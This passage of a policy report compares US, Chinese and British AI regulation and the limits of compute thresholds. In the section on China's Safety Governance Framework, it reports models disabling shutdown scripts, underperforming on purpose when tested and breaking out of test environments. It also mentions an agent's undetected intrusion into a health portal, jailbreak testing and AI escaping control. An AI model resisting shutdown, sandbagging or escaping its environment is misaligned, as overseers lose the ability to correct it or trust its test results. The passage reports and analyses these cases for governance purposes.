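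OpenAI's case fits this reasoning, since the company gave up a launch it had already planned. But Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and a company might also agree because it shares the government's concern or wants government contracts. The two cases show that the administration has an informal veto, meaning it can probably stop a release that worries it, at least for a while. They don't show that every new frontier model needs government approval, as licensing normally requires.

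### The legal basis for the June controls

The veto's strength depends partly on whether the courts would uphold it. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the restrictions novel and uncertain. The department cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That power fits the restrictions better.

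The harder problem is whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An engineer who copies a model's weights clearly receives the technology, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release.

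The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because foreign developers can use the model's answers to train their own models, which is called distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of that code. Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead argue that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all use by foreigners only if the model's filters were too weak to stop them. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.

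In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This also supports the government's critics, because it suggests that existing law did not already cover such access. The administration had itself repealed a Biden-era rule that put the weights of advanced models under export control.

Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the restrictions on 23 June. The department lifted them a week later, so a court had less reason to decide the question. A company facing similar restrictions in the future would therefore have the same uncertainty, and might prefer to negotiate for two weeks rather than litigate for two years.

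### What outsiders cannot check

The government has good reasons to keep its tests secret. If it published a hacking test, attackers would learn what it considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure. The government could disclose who makes each decision, how long a review may last and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions.

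In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists some of what outsiders don't know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. The public also has no list of the models that agencies have reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often the agencies asked for a delay, or whether they treated a company that had quarrelled with the administration more harshly than its competitors.

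The secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the reviews improve safety. If a released model helps criminals attack a hospital, outsiders may not know whether the test was poor, the agencies ran out of time, or the developer never submitted the model, and each failure needs a different remedy.

Few of the critics want the government to lose the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and review by a judge. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. The administration has less reason to want such a law, because the law would require it to publish its criteria and defend its decisions in court.

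## How does China regulate AI at home and promote its approach abroad?

China began requiring companies to have chatbots checked before release in August 2023, nearly three years before the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. China publishes its main tests, including the number of questions and the pass mark, while the American framework is secret. But the Chinese tests mostly concern the text a chatbot produces, and officials learn little from them about whether the model can break into a computer network.

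### One use of AI at a time

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes most of the rules, often with other ministries. Each set of rules covers one use of AI.

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised suggestions; file influential algorithms with the CAC |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; have users get consent before altering someone's face or voice |
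| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Assess and file a public service before launch |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks in the file |
| Human-like AI | July 2026 | Avoid emotional manipulation; protect children |

Chinese lawyers call this "small, quick and nimble" lawmaking. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends it in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He argues that one law for all industries might contain little but vague principles, because they use AI so differently. Narrow rules, court cases and local experiments also give lawmakers experience to draw on when they write a national law.

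The drawback is that the rules overlap. A companion app with an artificial voice falls under at least four of the five sets, and its maker has to work out how they fit together.

### Before a chatbot opens to the public

The 2023 rules don't apply to a company while it uses its model only internally or for research. Before offering the model as a public chatbot, the company must assess the service's security. In February 2024, TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that works with the CAC, explained how to do this assessment.

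Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 test questions from a larger set covering 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A developer could pass this test by making the model refuse to discuss politics at all, so another test requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

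The company sends its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can run its own tests and ask for changes. The 2023 rules don't call this filing a licence, but it works much like one because in practice the company waits for the regulator to accept it. Foreign companies file too. Shanghai announced on 15 July 2026 that Apple Intelligence had completed the process, and added 16 more services on 27 July, according to Yicai's *全国人大常委会将推进制定备案审查专门法律* (2026). A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's filed model goes through a simpler registration.

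After the launch, the company must label what the chatbot generates. It must also stop any illegal output it discovers, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

### Companions, agents and phones

China's newest binding rules on AI services deal with emotional dependence. They cover services that imitate a human personality to offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or study tools, according to the law firm Hunton in *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. A provider must submit a security assessment when it launches such a service and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

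China's new rules for AI services that simulate human interaction ban practices such as flattering users excessively, making them dependent and manipulating them into unreasonable decisions (Guo, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Apps must also suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and may not offer minors a virtual partner, according to *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that cites Bloomberg.

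The same article puts the fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) for serious harm to a user's life or health. These are the highest fines that the State Council, China's cabinet, generally lets ministries set without a supporting statute. They are trivial for a large company, but the regulator can also bar a service from registering new users or shut it down.

Companies seem to take that threat seriously. Sing Tao Headline's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced they would close their "agent" features on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Doubao's notice cited only a product adjustment, but the shared date suggests that the rules were the reason. By then, Shanghai officials had removed more than 14,000 agents in a wider campaign against the misuse of AI.

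In May, three government bodies published a policy that treats "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It calls on developers to detect, block and recover from improper actions, and says users should keep the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* points out that this is a policy document, so it doesn't bind companies as ministry rules do. Officials also want agents to spread quickly, and the policy supports a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027, as cnyes' *中國三部門聯合發表新規 推動智能體規範應用與創新發展* reports.

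The industry ministry has more direct power over devices, because phones need its licence to connect to Chinese networks. IT Home's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* reports that a notice of 6 November requires phones, tablets and wearables with built-in agents to pass compatibility tests and a fraud-risk assessment. A manufacturer that upgrades an agent online must also submit a report and wait for an expert review before formally offering the new service.

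Some proposals would ease the rules for companies. On 26 November, the National Data Administration published draft rules under which a developer that had taken reasonable steps to prevent illegal output could face less liability or none. IT Home's *国家数据局：建立人工智能企业输出的风险防控机制，支持和鼓励为数据付费* reports that a company could also keep its rights in a model if some of the training data were later found to break the rules, though it would still be held responsible for the breach.

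### The AI law that hasn't come

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. In the preface to its 2026 plan, it promised faster work on "comprehensive legislation", but it did not include an AI law among the 14 bills it planned to submit that year, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Under the legislature's own plan, officials are to draft AI legislation, but there is no set date for debating it.

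China's planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up work on the AI Law, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). It made a similar promise on 3 November. China still had no national AI statute then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and one is very unlikely before 2027.

A statute could set much higher fines than a ministry can. Zhi also wants to move filing and security assessment from ministry rules into a higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority. But he thinks lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work. Since AI keeps changing, officials could justify waiting almost indefinitely by saying they don't yet understand how it develops.

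The amended Cybersecurity Law partly fills the gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes the law's first provisions on AI, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. The provisions commit the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Ministries can cite these commitments when they write new rules, but the provisions don't specify what a developer must do before releasing a model.

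### The Safety Governance Framework

China deals with the gravest risks mainly through guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which follows versions from 2024 and 2025, came out at a cybersecurity event in Jinan on 14 September. It is not a law and carries no penalties. However, the committee also drafts national standards, so some of its recommendations may later become binding. The framework sorts risks into three groups:

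- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as false answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and flaws in chips.
- Application risks arise when people use AI. For example, an agent may have more permissions than it needs, a robot may injure someone, or a criminal may use a model to attack a network.
- Derivative risks affect society, culture and the environment. This group also includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

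*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the 2025 version already showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The 2026 version gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task. Others performed worse on purpose after detecting that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. The committee also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

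An appendix proposes that each AI agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk actions. It also says that when a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any remaining processes. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. These controls limit the damage an agent can do with its permissions, but they work less well against a model that hides its abilities from testers, because the company may not know which actions are high-risk.

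China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the world's first. But China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

### Does China regulate only speech?

China requires companies to file public chatbots with the government before launch, which no American company has to do. It regulates the training and internal use of frontier models less, with no counterpart to the EU's compute threshold or to the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish.

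China's AI rules censor speech, but they also address other harms. The content tests have precise pass marks, and even the rules on companion apps begin their list of bans with content that harms national security or incites subversion. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, however, require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns orders, and forbid online shops from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The rules on emotional dependence and on agents built into phones also cover much more than speech.

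A fairer criticism is that the tests China requires before launch focus on content, while its most detailed advice on hacking and loss of control is voluntary. A chatbot could pass every content test and still be very good at finding flaws in a bank's software. The agent standard could change this, depending on what it requires and whether officials enforce it.

### The Action Plan and a new organisation

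Abroad, China presents itself as a partner for countries that have little say over AI. It published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump released his plan to sell more American AI to the world. The non-binding Chinese plan called for shared computing infrastructure, open-source development, common technical standards, help for poorer countries and a leading role for the United Nations.

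Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that, according to a Foreign Ministry official, it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would accept any willing government. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will be based, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and 10 African countries among the founders. None of the 29 is in the G7 group of rich democracies or the EU.

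Five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the number of founding members had risen to 38, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

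The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries. He did not say it would have the power to inspect AI developers or impose rules on its members. It was still being set up, so it had no record to judge.

Supporters see WAICO as a forum for countries left out elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the Shanghai conference the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table, KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports. A UN Development Programme representative told the same conference that many countries lack the basic capacity to develop and manage AI, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路*.

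Sceptics see WAICO as a way to promote Chinese standards and exports. China used the conference to launch an initiative on international standards for connecting agents, and TC260's framework names WAICO as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards. The framework also lists export controls by "individual countries" among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This presents a Chinese grievance against the United States as a safety problem for other governments to discuss. China says the UN should play the main role in governing AI, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports, but it has based WAICO in Shanghai.

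Both readings can be right. A country such as Laos might get training and computing power it couldn't otherwise afford, and build its public services to Chinese specifications in return. Changing suppliers later would be expensive, even if no rule prevented it. The risk is smaller if other countries' companies can also meet the standards WAICO adopts, and if members can get help without buying Chinese products.

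## Why does the United Kingdom test frontier models but not regulate them?

China makes companies pass tests before they open a chatbot to the public. British officials examine models more closely for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but a developer can refuse to take part and can release its model whatever the results. The AI Security Institute runs these tests. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain has tested frontier models without regulating them since 2023, under three prime ministers.

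### Existing regulators and shared principles

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In it, ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force of their own, and the paper contained no plan for an AI law or an AI regulator. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the financial and data protection regulators deal with it under laws they already enforce.

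The idea is that the harm AI does depends on how people use it, and that regulators who know an industry can update their guidance without waiting for Parliament. In April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises this approach as adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical staff to carry it out. The laws they enforce also have gaps. Computer Weekly reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, commissioned a legal analysis from the data rights agency AWO, which found that data protection and equality law often fail to protect people from harm or give them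 an effective remedy. And because a frontier model can be used in many industries, no industry regulator is responsible for the company that trains it.

### How the institute tests a model

Sunak's government dealt with this last gap by hiring experts. It set up a task force in 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security and crime, not bias or free speech. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) points out that the institute's researchers can look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

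A test starts when a company gives the institute access to a model, preferably before release. Staff first measure what the model can do by asking it chemistry and biology questions and comparing its answers with those of experts, or by giving it hacking tools and seeing how far it gets into a practice network. They then try to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks. They also study what Mondaq (2026) calls "cheating", when a model goes outside its task or breaks the rules it was given. The institute's research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

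Testers need time as well as access. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 200 attempts have a 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% chance of missing it, and they need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. A company that hands over its model a few days before launch can truthfully say the institute tested it, even if the testers had little chance of finding a rare flaw.

The institute doesn't approve models. It has said it would not "designate any particular AI system as 'safe'" or take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Its access to models depends on promises companies made at the 2023 summit. By May 2024, a Commons committee was already worried by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, WiredGov reports. The committee asked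 which models the institute had tested and whether it had requested changes. Anthropic, however, let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to Jackson (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour won the July 2024 election and said it would place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In its reply to the committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult shortly on binding rules and to give the institute a statutory basis, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding. Companies had promised to allow testing before release,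 so the bill could have made those tests compulsory.

The government never introduced the bill. In 2025, according to press reports, ministers delayed it first to stay in step with the Trump administration and then to combine it with rules on copyright. In June 2026 Lord Holmes, who has long campaigned for an AI law, urged the government to end its "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach", as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records. When peers asked about AI legislation again six weeks later, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the institute's research, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

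Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that month. Mondaq found no movement towards an AI bill under Burnham, and doesn't expect the next King's Speech, in which governments announce their bills, before late 2027. That would be about 40 months after the promise, and the EU took no longer than that to bring the AI Act from proposal into force.

Burnham also broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been working on the bill. AI strategy and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and a new AI Taskforce joined them at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to an enlarged business department. The people who test models are therefore no longer in the same department as those who would write a law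 about them, although Narayan, who is now AI minister and attends cabinet, has a post in both.

According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the break-up "a big mistake". Losing staff would hurt the institute more than most public bodies, because companies cooperate with it for its expertise.

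### How Washington cut off the testers

In September 2026 the institute published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's new model, Mythos 5.1. That month Bloomberg reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's refusal to give access to this request. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

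The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister was confident that the institute could test the latest models, NDTV Profit reports, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be realistic about how long any deal would hold.

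Britain had planned for a company refusing access, but here a foreign government came between the institute and companies that had worked with it for years. A British law would not have solved the problem by itself. If Parliament had made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, Anthropic would have faced opposite demands from two governments and would probably have obeyed the one with power over its staff and most of its business. It could have kept the model out of Britain at a fairly small cost. Still, a legal duty would have given British ministers something to bargain with, when all they could do was ask.

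### The measures of October 2026

Narayan announced the renewed testing on 12 October in a speech about protecting Britain from AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the accompanying measures.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Use frontier AI to find flaws in government systems | Government | Extends pilots that found over 1,000 flaws |
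| Plan the response to incidents involving AI agents | Government agencies | Work under way |
| Protect essential services from AI that escapes human control | Probably operators, such as hospitals and utilities | Possible changes to a cyber security bill |
| Report serious AI incidents and near misses | Undecided | Under consideration |
| Check developers' claims about their models | Undecided | Details promised within months |

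None of this was legally binding on frontier developers when Narayan announced it. The minister told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but had no legal power to enforce this.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords, mainly covers organisations that AI might attack. It would impose tougher security rules on data centres and IT service providers and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report it, but the agent's developer would not. Victims also can't report attacks that nobody notices. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). She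 wants any reporting duty to come with monitoring of agents while they run.

Some peers wanted to go further and let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre as a last resort. The government rejected this "kill switch", telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is true, but it is a weak reason to do without the power, because ministers might still need to stop an agent that was attacking British hospitals from a British data centre.

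### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower, evade or displace the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

Under the draft, anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government would also have to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power and make developers take precautions against improving "precursor skills" such as hacking and manipulating people.

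The ban would affect existing work as well as future machines. The draft makes it a crime to pursue AI that does a substantial part of AI research without a person approving each major step. It also presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever a developer materially improves a model's ability to hack on its own. A company building a better tool for finding software flaws might therefore have to show that it had taken the risk seriously. In Britain the ban would affect Google DeepMind most, and the company could move the work abroad, so the draft also commits the government to seeking an international ban.

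More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

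The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general purpose, was due on 13 November. That debate seems not to have taken place, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. In the later debate, Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

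### Is it enough to test?

The British approach has produced expertise. The institute's budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, which has about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The EU's AI Office has legal powers but only about 40 people working on AI safety. The institute can also start testing for a new danger as soon as its staff know how, without waiting for legislators to amend a threshold. Companies may show it more because it can't fine them.

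The institute's advice reaches the top of government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute told Burnham in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and warned that the world was near a tipping point.

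But Burnham's response also shows the limits of advice. The prime minister asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The autumn Budget had set aside another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. The money will pay for more tests, but the developer still decides whether to delay a release if a test reveals a serious danger.

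The Commons business and science committee has called for a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. In its report, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. The institute would remain a separate body that supplies technical evidence. Keeping it separate would preserve some of the companies' trust, but probably not all of it, because its findings could lead to an order from the regulator.

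The committee has the better case. Relying on voluntary tests made sense in 2023, when officials were still learning how to examine a frontier model and could easily have written bad requirements into law. By late 2026 they had three years of experience, and the institute itself was warning that safety techniques might not keep up.

Britain's small market limits what a new regulator could achieve. A pause in training would apply to laboratories in Britain but not those in California, and a developer might withdraw a product rather than accept a long delay. A duty to report serious incidents would be much less likely to drive companies away. Large frontier developers already have to make such reports in California and the EU, so reporting to a British regulator too would add little work.

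## Which kinds of rule keep up with a changing technology?

The regulator that the British committee proposes would need rules to enforce, and a rule about AI can go out of date as quickly as a model. According to Smuha, companies need to be able to predict what a rule will require, but the rule also has to be flexible enough to follow the technology. Legislators can prescribe a number or a procedure, which is easy to check but which the technology can easily outgrow. Or they can state the result they want and let companies work out how to achieve it, as the GDPR largely does. The GDPR protects personal data whether a clerk, a simple program or a neural network handles them, so new software doesn't make it obsolete. Most AI laws mix both methods.

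### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a rule of the numerical kind. A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains the 6. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the 4.06×10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

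| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 5×10¹¹ | 3×10¹⁰ |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.5×10¹³ | 2×10¹³ |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.5×10²⁵ | 3.6×10²⁴ |
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Threshold in US texts, 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

N includes only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use a small share of their parameters for each token. If the large model used a tenth of its parameters this way, its training compute would be 4.5×10²⁴, below the EU threshold.

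Outsiders can roughly check a developer's figure for training compute against the number of chips and the training time. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and from the formula can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.5×10²⁵ operations might therefore report 8×10²⁴ without arousing suspicion.

### Getting more ability from less training

Suppose a developer uses distillation, and the large model in the table guides the small one on 10¹² of the small model's training tokens. Running the large model takes about 2N operations per token, so this adds 2 × (5×10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations. Erben and colleagues would count these but not the 4.5×10²⁵ operations used to train the large model. The small model's total rises to 4.6×10²⁴, still less than half the EU threshold, although the small model has acquired some of the large model's ability.

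What to count is less clear when the large model only writes text for the small one to learn from. Writing the text doesn't change the small model's weights, which is a reason not to count it, but the AI Act's preamble lists it among the methods that improve a model before release. An inspector would also struggle to tell which model wrote a dataset.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, and the chips exchange updated weights less often than in ordinary training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this makes it easier to spread training across several sites, where regulators are less likely to notice it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards its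 compute threshold. But a developer can change a model considerably without adding much to total compute, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

None of these thresholds counts the computing done when a model is used. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. A user who runs 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance that at least one succeeds, yet the model's training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly.

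*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues, however, that a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much computing might waste most of it. But developers were quickly finding ways to make more of it useful.

### Is a compute threshold still useful?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain for a fixed compute threshold to work. Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but reply that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because the Commission can add smaller models itself. This is a fair defence of the EU's version, provided officials find out when a smaller model is dangerous. The American draft is more rigid because officials could only recommend a new definition of a frontier model, which Congress would then have to adopt.

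Ansari concludes that compute thresholds work as a first screen but not as a whole system of regulation. That seems right, because officials can use a threshold to choose which models to examine first, but they need other evidence to decide what a model can do.

Several measures could supplement or replace it:

- **Capability tests** measure dangerous skills directly, as the classified American hacking test does. The results arrive only after the developer has paid for training, and a model may hide what it can do.
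- **Company size** is easy to check and doesn't depend on training methods. The Obernolte–Trahan draft requires safety plans and audits only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with rich investors and few sales could train a leading model and escape these duties.
- **Reach**, meaning how widely people use a model, matters for harms such as misinformation. But CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* warns that it could bring many more providers under the rules, and that regulators would need new expertise.
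- **A second, lower threshold** could apply to models whose developers have trained them to benefit from long reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests 10²⁴ operations, which would catch the small model in the table if it had such training.
- **Controls at the time of use** would make cloud companies check customers or watch for suspicious requests. Ansari found that 15 of 20 such methods had a technical basis already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy.

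### Delegated powers, standards and codes

Legislators can put long-lasting duties in a statute and let officials update the details. In the EU, the Commission must revise the AI Act's compute threshold when technology makes that necessary. It can do so without a new round of legislation, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object.

So far this has not made the threshold change any faster. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models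 were about to cross the threshold. In September 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. In an interview published by United Daily News, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel said he expected hundreds of models to pass it within a few years.

Even with a quick procedure for changing the threshold, officials still have to decide what it is for. If it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues prefer, they should raise it as developers train larger ones. They could set it automatically at a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5×10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵, and the large model in the table would fall below it despite being as capable as before.

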